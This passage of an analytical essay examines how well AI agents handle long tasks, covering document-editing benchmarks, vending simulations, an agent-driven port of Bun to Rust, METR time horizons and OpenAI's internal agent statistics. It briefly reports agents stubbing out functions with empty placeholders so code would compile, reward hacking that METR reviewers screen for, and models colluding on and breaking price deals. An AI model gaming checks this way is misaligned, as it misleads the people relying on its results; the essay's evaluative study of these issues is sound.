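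Cutting a task into isolated steps can also keep a model from noticing errors. *LEAD* (2026), which tests models on long puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi, calls this method "atomic decomposition". The model sees only the current state and produces one move and the next state. This keeps old errors out of the context, but if the state itself is wrong, the model has no record from which to discover that. MAKER avoided the problem by letting almost no wrong state reach the next step.

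### Documents that people hand over

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) studied something closer to ordinary office work, which rarely comes with a known strategy and a million identical steps. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, published in April 2026, covers 52 professional fields, from accounting to crystallography and music notation. It uses real documents and editing instructions that a user might plausibly give.

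Scoring long chains of edits normally requires someone to write the right answer for each stage. The researchers avoided this by using reversible edits. In one example, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and is then told to merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. Ten round trips make 20 edits, and the score is the similarity between the final document and the original. The scoring programs compare content, so changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

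All 19 models lost content. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

About 80 percent of all the damage came from critical failures, defined as losses of at least ten points in a single round trip. The typical run therefore went nearly perfectly for a while and then lost a large piece of the document at once, rather than decaying a little with every edit. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder for a user to notice.

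Each edit took place in a new session, so self-conditioning on a chat history can't explain these results. The errors carried over in the document itself. Once the butter has been changed from 200 g to 800 g, nothing in the recipe shows the original amount, so later sessions start from the wrong figure. In the on-track and off-track model, the repair rate was close to zero.

Even here, the losses slowed as the runs went on, though they never stopped completely. The researchers extended some runs to 100 edits. GPT 5.4 kept 72.9 percent of the content after the first 20 edits and 58.7 percent after all 100. If it had kept losing the same proportion every 20 edits, only about 21 percent would have remained. The longer runs repeated the same edits, and by then the most fragile parts of the documents had probably already gone.

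Several results cast doubt on whether a better set-up would solve the problem. Giving four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code lowered their scores by six points on average, and by three for GPT 5.4, though Laban and colleagues used a basic scaffold and say a better one might do better. Longer documents were much harder, with GPT 5.4 finishing at 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Irrelevant files in the context also did more damage as the run went on.

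Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it without loss. Nobody ran tests during the main experiment, so external checks could not have helped the models there. Laban and colleagues link the result to earlier findings that LLMs do best in fields where software can verify answers and reward the model during training. If that is the explanation, external checks during training can make a model more reliable, and it may then need fewer of them during a run.

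The benchmark is also severe, because people seldom ask for an edit and then for its exact reversal. A score after 20 edits includes mistakes in ten reversals that most users would never request. Scores also rose quickly, from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months for the best GPT model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

### Running a business for a year

Agents in business simulations get delayed and unclear feedback from their surroundings. *Vending-Bench* (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Every sub-task was simple, yet performance often deteriorated over long runs. According to the AI research organisation Epoch AI, the safety-testing company Andon Labs built a successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent runs the business for a simulated year. The agent handles stock, prices and daily fees, and deals with suppliers who may act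 against its interests. The headline score is the average of five runs.

In a competitive version from the summer of 2026, three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Each model's balance depends on what its rivals do, so it isn't comparable to scores from runs without competitors.

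An agent's final bank balance is a real external check on its performance, but it shows little about what went wrong. An agent that ends the year with little cash may have lost track of its stock in March or chosen bad prices from the start. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It links performance to individual sites and tracks it over time. The agent faces the same difficulty during the run, because its decisions affect stock and cash long after it makes them, and a falling balance does not show which decision caused it.

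### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

A much longer project succeeded in May 2026. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and it was written mostly in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move 535,496 lines of it into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Jarred Sumner is not a neutral source, because he created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

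Sumner set up about 50 workflows, each a loop in which agents wrote code, reviewed it and applied the corrections. At peak, about 64 agents were working at once. He estimates that the work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year.

The main external check was Bun's existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so could test the Rust version in exactly the same way as the Zig version. On Linux it contained more than 60,000 tests with about 1.4 million assertions. None of the agents' first draft worked. The Rust compiler, which does not build programs that contain certain kinds of mistake, reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents used the list as a queue of jobs. They then turned to the tests, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May the whole suite passed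 on all six platforms. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

The agents also checked one another's code, with at least two reviewers for each writer. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. This is a practical way to make a model's checks more independent of its mistakes. The reviewers caught, for example, code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

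Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong he generally corrected the process and let the agents redo the code. Before Claude wrote any code, he spent about three hours working out translation rules with it, and he tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, agents began issuing commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work, so he had the workflow changed to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, agents replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders, which the compiler accepted. Sumner noticed and gave the reviewers a new rule that stopped it.

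Some errors got past the checks. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked until the port broke them, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, Rust removed a necessary instruction from the finished product but left it in the version developers use for testing. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release.

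The programmer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his copy of Claude Code in July and found the number of an unreleased Bun version and the names of 563 Rust source files. He concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. This is some outside evidence for Sumner's claim that the code works in practice, but it shows little about how many faults remain.

### When errors stay bounded

Komoroske's first premise, that errors compound when a model works on its own output, holds in only some set-ups. Models that answered the running-total task without thinking did worse than a constant error rate predicts, because their mistakes led to more mistakes. Documents edited 100 times lost less than a constant rate predicts. MAKER's small model made many errors, but none carried over to the next step.

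The timing of corrections seems to matter a great deal. MAKER settled every move before starting the next one, while the Bun agents built a lot on faulty code and repaired it later. Later repair worked because the agents could still check the code against the old program and its tests. A document edited over successive sessions can't be repaired this way if nobody keeps the original. Saving the original and comparing the two versions would be an obvious remedy, and for some errors it would need no human judgment.

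His second premise is that only contact with the world outside the model can stop errors from compounding. MAKER is a counterexample, at least for tasks where each step is small and the right answer is the one the model gives most often. Thinking is a weaker counterexample, since it stopped earlier errors from causing later ones but did not prevent fresh mistakes. o3 and GPT 5, which both reason before answering, each lost about half the content of the documents they edited. The premise looks much more reasonable for work like the Bun port, where plausible code may be wrong in a way that several copies of the same model would miss. The compiler and the tests found thousands of errors that the reviewing agents had let through.

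A check also limits only the errors it can detect. Empty functions compiled just as finished ones did, and the test suite missed 19 regressions. In both runs that held up, people had also decided in advance what a correct result would look like, which is much harder in work that has no automatic check.

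## How the length of tasks models can finish has grown

Keeping a running total, editing a document and running a vending business require different abilities, so results on them can't show how fast models are improving at long tasks in general. Comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 requires a common scale. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to finish it, and the claim that the length of tasks models can finish has grown exponentially rests mostly on METR's measurements.

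### From timed people to a curve

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they complete its tasks as quickly as possible. It hires people with about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one slow person from dominating the result. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If there are no successful times, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help.

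For most of 2026, METR used a set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). Its 228 tasks take people from about a second to more than 20 hours, and METR groups them into about 80 families of similar tasks. Agents usually attempt each task six to eight times, working until they finish or reach a limit on time or tokens. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers then look at attempts that may involve reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring software without doing the task as intended, and change the score where necessary.

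The next step is to fit a curve for each model. If t is the length of a task, and h and β are two numbers that describe the model, its chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight to 16. The fitted values of h and β are the ones that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Each task is weighted by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

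The formula gives an 80 percent success rate at a task length of h × (1/4)^(1/β). On TH1.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.595. For a one-hour task, t/h is about 1/12 and (t/h)^β is 0.228, so the predicted chance of success is 1/1.228, or 81 percent.

A time horizon is a point on a fitted curve, so a model with a 12-hour horizon will finish some longer tasks and fail some much shorter ones. To get a confidence interval, METR's software draws random samples of task families, tasks and attempts, then repeats the fit on each sample.

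### From 3.5 minutes to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
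| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR published the estimates in the first five rows in January 2026. In March it corrected a mistake in the fitting, a penalty on steep curves that had raised the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction but the one for Opus 4.5 does not, so the table probably understates the increase between them. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

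The horizon grew about 205-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, which is 7.7 doublings in just under three years, or one about every four and a half months. The estimated doubling time depends a good deal on the starting date and the tasks, as the figures below show. The last column converts each doubling time into annual growth.

| Models and task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original suite (TH1) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
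| Since 2023, TH1 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, TH1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, TH1 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, TH1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from a change in the test tasks. When METR moved from the TH1 task suite to TH1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and Opus 4.5's by 11 percent, and it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent. Because the earlier estimates fell and the later ones rose, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days with mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

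Still, growth since 2024 has been faster than the long-run trend on both suites. This led Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, to revise a forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. In January, her median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, her forecasts already seemed much too conservative to her.

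METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, citing the news site The Information. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks models can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new task suite includes much longer tasks than the old one. The update also covers work that calls for judgement, on which models still fall short of people.

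If a working week means 40 hours, Astra reached the top of Cotra's range and about twice what the long-run trend implied. That comparison is rough because the figure is second-hand and the previous change of suite alone changed GPT-5's result by 55 percent. Growth was still faster than its old rate, but the new doubling time is longer than the 89 days estimated in January, so the figures don't show growth getting steadily faster through 2026.

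### The gap between 50 and 80 percent

A 50 percent horizon is the task length at which an agent fails half the time. After the Mythos Preview result, Marcus objected that such a low bar does not address reliability at all, and reliability determines whether someone has to check the work. The 80 percent horizon is only slightly more informative about this, since few employers would leave a system unsupervised if it failed one time in five.

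Ord's constant-hazard model predicts that a model's 50 percent horizon will be 3.1 times as long as its 80 percent horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about four. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the original suite, a ratio of nearly 11. Its 80 percent horizon was about the same as that of older models. The ratio for Opus 4.6 was about ten.

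A high ratio means a flat curve, so the model does better on very long tasks than a constant hazard would predict, and worse on short ones. The table compares the curve fitted to Opus 4.6 with a constant-hazard curve that has the same 12-hour horizon.

| Length of task for a person | Success on the fitted curve | Success with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 94% |
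| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |

On the fitted curve, an agent with a 12-hour horizon fails about one 15-minute task in 11. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the agent would fail about one in 70. If the fitted curve is right, people can't infer from a 12-hour horizon that it's safe to leave an agent alone with an hour's work.

However, the curve may be too flat. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Each such failure is so improbable under a steep curve that the best fit is a shallower one, which lowers the 80 percent horizon and raises the 50 percent horizon. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered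 results were strictly better. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, which reduced the ratio between the two horizons to about four.

These failures on easy tasks lend little support to Komoroske's argument about compounding errors, because a model has hardly any time to accumulate errors in a one-minute task. If the failures are the model's mistakes and not faults in the tasks, they are still a reason to check even short pieces of work.

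It is also doubtful that newer models have flatter curves than older ones. METR compared several methods of fitting the data by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting a model's results on it from the rest. The method that predicted best gave every model the same slope. After an adjustment for errors in the task lengths, it put Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 51 minutes for 50 percent success and 1 hour 30 minutes for 80 percent, a ratio of about five. Kwa and colleagues had found ratios of four to six for earlier models. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80 percent horizon of four hours, and its 50 percent horizon is at least 16 hours, so its ratio is at least four. A ratio of four to six is therefore more believable than one of ten, but it is still above 3.1.

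Models have reached 80 percent success about a year, or somewhat less, after earlier models reached 50 percent on tasks of similar length. Opus 4.6 could do 70-minute tasks with 80 percent success in February 2026, a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 60-minute tasks with 50 percent success. Mythos Preview could do four-hour tasks with 80 percent success less than a year after GPT-5 could do 3.6-hour tasks with 50 percent success.

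Nobody has measured how far the 99 percent horizon lags behind the 50 and 80 percent horizons. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 percent trends are so similar. It doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Marcus is right that there is no data at the reliability most jobs require, but the growth at 80 percent counts against his suggestion that models have progressed only at the low bar of 50 percent.

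An agent's failures at the 50 percent horizon are also concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, four attempts would produce at least one success on about 65 percent of all the tasks, and no number of attempts would raise that above 67 percent. If it had an even chance on every attempt at every task, four attempts would be enough for 94 percent. Restarting the agent is the easiest intervention, but it would not help with the third of tasks that the agent always fails, where somebody would have to give it information it lacked or do the work themselves.

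### How much of the trend survives scrutiny

The scale is weakest at the task lengths that newer models have reached. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and used estimates for the other 26. TH1.1 still improved on the original suite, which had 14 tasks of that length, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval dropped from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

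A progress report from METR (2026) describes even the larger suite as nearly saturated by February. To locate a model's limit, evaluators need tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. Lee concluded that the result showed Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors but not by how much, and that the acceleration of those months might be a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

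A handful of tasks can change a time-horizon estimate by hours. About 15 percent of the suite is public, and when METR left out those tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from five AI research tasks that METR took from a benchmark called RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in between none and half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in between 86 and 100 percent. Training on the published tasks could explain this gain, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The tasks involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at. Its skill is therefore probably real, but 12 hours may be a poor guide to its performance on other long tasks.

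The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. These random errors inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times will include many whose length was overestimated. Capping every task at eight hours lowers the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15 percent.

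A more elaborate correction is to add noise to the task lengths, measure how much the horizon rises, and extrapolate back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6 this gives a 50 percent horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. METR warns against relying on these numbers, and it can't rule out that the 50 percent horizon should be reduced by anywhere from nothing to 60 percent.

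Other errors push the estimate down. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so people who gave up or would have taken very long don't count towards a task's length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

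Doubling times were much steadier, changing by less than 10 percent in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. If people really need twice as long as METR recorded for every task, then the horizons of GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 both double, so the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that changes with task length affects the doubling time. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger people. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this and asked METR for it.

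The software used to run the agents matters less. When METR moved from its own system to one developed by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the old tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Of five models, only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different scores statistically, and METR found no systematic pattern in the tasks where results differed most.

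The scale also depends on whom METR times, and those people come to each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer. Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. At that extreme, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would be about 72 minutes for someone who already knew the work. A manager who compares an agent with an experienced colleague will therefore find it much less impressive than the chart suggests, even if the manager's judgment and the chart are both accurate. A constant discount like this would again leave the doubling time unchanged.

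Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. Bias in the sample would mostly affect the level of the horizons, and would affect the trend only if it differed between short and long tasks.

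Witkin's complaint about the tasks is harder to answer, and much of it comes from METR's own paper. Software can score every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks require careful use of a limited resource or carry heavy penalties for mistakes. Because mistakes are seldom penalized heavily, the results will make agents look safer to leave unsupervised than they are. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Those other trends make Witkin's "almost nothing" an overstatement, but he has good reason to object when people read the chart as a forecast of which jobs AI can take over.

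### Longer horizons and the need for people

Komoroske expected compounding errors to keep models dependent on people for a long time. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, GPT-4 had about an 18 percent chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person, and Opus 4.6 had about 0.1 percent. The constant hazard is only an approximation, but any reasonable curve through METR's data shows the same large change. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon were five hours, the low end of its confidence interval, it would be about 90 times GPT-4's. Models can finish much longer tasks even while errors compound, if the rate of uncorrected errors keeps falling this quickly.

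This evidence doesn't refute his claim that each gain in quality costs exponentially more, because METR plots horizons against release dates, not developers' spending. The trend could continue for some time if developers kept paying the rising costs, but a shortage of money or computing power could then slow or stop it.

The measurements also omit a good deal of human work. METR's agents do their tasks alone, but people wrote the instructions, chose what would count as success and built the software that scores the attempts. METR uses that software to identify which half of the attempts failed. A business that gives an agent a 12-hour task without such software often needs someone to read the result to find out whether the agent succeeded.

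Checking a model's work may still come to take less time relative to the work itself. Suppose a person needs one hour to judge whether a 12-hour task has gone well. If each attempt is independent and has a 50 percent chance of success, she would judge two results on average to get a good one, which would take her two hours instead of 12. The saving would be smaller in practice, since agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. GPT-4 would have needed someone to look at its work every few minutes. A longer horizon can therefore greatly reduce the supervision needed per hour of work, even if a person still checks every finished task.

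The length of tasks agents can finish depends on the kind of work, and it is shorter for the work people actually give them than for METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a 46 percent success rate in October on its own two-to-four-hour research tasks, which suggests a 50 percent horizon of a few hours at most. That same year, the best model on METR's new suite reached a horizon of about a week.

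## How often people step in during real work

On 6 September and 18 November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how its agents handle work given to them by its own research staff. The tasks were things people at the company needed done, not tests designed for scoring, and they sometimes came with vague instructions or faulty tools. The figures therefore give some idea of how often agents need help under ordinary conditions.

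### What OpenAI counted

For the September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records of work into categories, to find out whether researchers' requests had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks with definite evidence of the outcome. It grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR times real people where it can. The chart of success over time leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

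These choices probably make the agents look somewhat better than they would on research as a whole. The classifier is more likely to set aside a decision about which idea to pursue as uncertain, because the decision may not show results for months, while a bug fix leaves clear evidence of success. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they presumably withhold much of the work they expect an agent to get wrong. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

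The November report gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Over seven months, the share of shorter tasks that agents finished alone rose from about a quarter to nearly half. In October, they still finished only about a third of the longer tasks alone.

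The September report has more direct evidence about help. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. If people step in at a constant rate, that means at least 0.69 interventions per successful task, or roughly one for every eight hours the work would take a person. The true rate may be much higher, because a task with ten interventions counts the same as a task with one. A one-line clarification also counts the same as a complete change of plan.

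Agents succeed more often with help than the November figures suggest. If more than half of successes on the longer tasks involved an intervention, the 13 percent that agents finished alone in March implies a total success rate above 26 percent. This assumes that the two reports count in the same way, which is doubtful. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated its methodology between them. Still, a person and an agent together clearly finish many tasks that the agent alone would not.

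A task that counts as unassisted may still need a person's attention afterwards. Work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" that they have to review closely before running anything at scale. This review happens after the task, so it doesn't count as an intervention, and a falling intervention rate would not necessarily mean that people spend less time checking.

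People do watch a much smaller share of agents' running time than they used to. The Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that agents' running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent-workdays" per researcher per day. An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous running, so the new level is about 46 hours a day. A researcher who did nothing but supervise for eight hours could watch about ten minutes of each of those hours. At the earlier level of four hours a day, she could have watched everything. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. Agents presumably spend some of this time waiting for a training run or doing work that nobody uses, so the hours are a poor measure of output. But a researcher running 16 agents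 does not fit Komoroske's description of a person correcting a model every few steps.

### Which tasks agents finish alone

The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines the OpenAI figures that have appeared in the company's own report and in the press. Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories, measured from August to October, and the others are narrower types of task.

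| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. It comes last even though models are usually at their best with code, as they were in DELEGATE-52, so a task is evidently not safe to delegate just because it involves code. One possible reason is that a serving system has to run fast on particular hardware alongside a lot of existing software, and a short test may not reveal that a change has made it slower. This is a guess, and the tasks may also differ in length.

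Some evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier also supports the high rate for technical questions. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. In the September report, OpenAI says that attendance fell during 2026 and that one team stopped holding sessions. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and as far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. Agents have taken over some of this help, which is itself a kind of intervention in other people's tasks.

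Google has begun to publish similar material. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on its newest model, finds that some parts of AI research and development at the company are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. This finding comes from a "holistic" assessment, which the blogger Zvi, in a piece also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes as running a variety of tests and then deciding how things look. He thinks this approach works if a company has a strong safety culture and fails if it doesn't. Google also released a chart of success by task length, much like OpenAI's but for a single period.

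### Naam's comparison

Naam uses these data to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's results imply because he adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty agent tools.

Naam compares these times with estimates derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models that METR has tested, the 80 percent time horizon roughly doubled with each extra five points on the index, so a model's score roughly predicts its horizon. The predicted horizons are nearly nine hours at OpenAI and about six at Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the observed figures. By his estimate, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, whose authors have since updated their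 forecasts, overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

The predicted horizons extrapolate beyond what METR has measured reliably. An error of five points on the index would double or halve the gap. Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80 percent horizon of four hours is 15 times his figure for OpenAI and about 27 times his figure for Google. These ratios compare different companies' models, but they use a measured horizon and are still large.

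Another part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured, since specialists may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If OpenAI's estimates of human time describe its own experienced staff, a task it counts as 16 minutes might take one of METR's testers up to 160 minutes. Dividing both gaps by ten leaves factors of about 3.3 and 4.1. Naam is right that a tenfold correction doesn't close the gap, but it leaves at most about two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the latest rate METR has reported. A threefold correction would leave gaps of 11 and 14.

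Naam accepts that exponential growth can make up for large gaps, since even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. His argument against short timelines therefore depends on his claim that the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted. Google's chart can't confirm this because it covers only one period.

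Four months is a short time to detect a change in trend. If horizons double every three and a half to four months, METR's trend implies only about one doubling between June and October. The claim that the gap is widening therefore depends on about one doubling that didn't appear in the data, and the tasks were also changing over that period.

### Two readings of four percentages

OpenAI's published results for the two groups of tasks allow a rough calculation of its internal time horizons. OpenAI does not itself report the estimates below.

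If we take the geometric midpoint of each group as its typical task length, tasks in the two-to-four-hour group take 2.8 hours and those in the four-to-eight-hour group take twice as long, 5.7 hours. In March, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 0.30 on the shorter tasks and 0.15 on the longer ones. In October they were 0.85 and 0.54. On a logistic curve of the kind METR uses, doubling the length of a task always divides the odds by the same factor. That factor was 2.0 in March and 1.6 in October.

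The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the odds are 1, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which they are 4. In March, halving a task's length doubled the odds, so raising them from 0.30 to 1 meant making tasks about 3.3 times shorter, which gives a 50 percent horizon of 51 minutes. Raising them from 0.30 to 4 meant making tasks about 13 times shorter, which gives an 80 percent horizon of 13 minutes. In October the starting odds were much better, but shortening a task helped less.

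| | March | October | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Both sides can use this table. Someone who expects AGI soon can cite the 50 percent horizon at OpenAI, which is doubling about every five months, not far from the pace on benchmarks. Naam can answer that the 80 percent horizon has barely moved. If METR's horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow nearly fourfold in the same seven months, so the gap between them and OpenAI's would have tripled at 80 percent success and grown by about half at 50 percent.

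A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If each takes 3.6 months, real work would reach today's predicted level in a year and a half, which could still fit a short timeline. If each takes 19 months, it would take eight years.

The 80 percent horizons are much less certain than the 50 percent ones, because all four success rates come from tasks of two hours or more and the calculation extends them down to a quarter of an hour. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32 percent instead of 35, the 50 percent horizon would have been 2.3 hours, almost unchanged, but the 80 percent horizon would have been 28 minutes, more than twice its March value. At 38 percent, the 80 percent horizon would have been about six and a half minutes, half its March value.

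The change in slope between March and October could be noise. A single slope for both months, the approach that worked best on METR's data, reproduces all four of OpenAI's percentages to within two points. With that slope, the 50 percent horizon rises from 37 minutes to 2.5 hours, and the 80 percent horizon rises from 7 minutes to 28. Both double about every three and a half months, so the widening gap Naam describes disappears.

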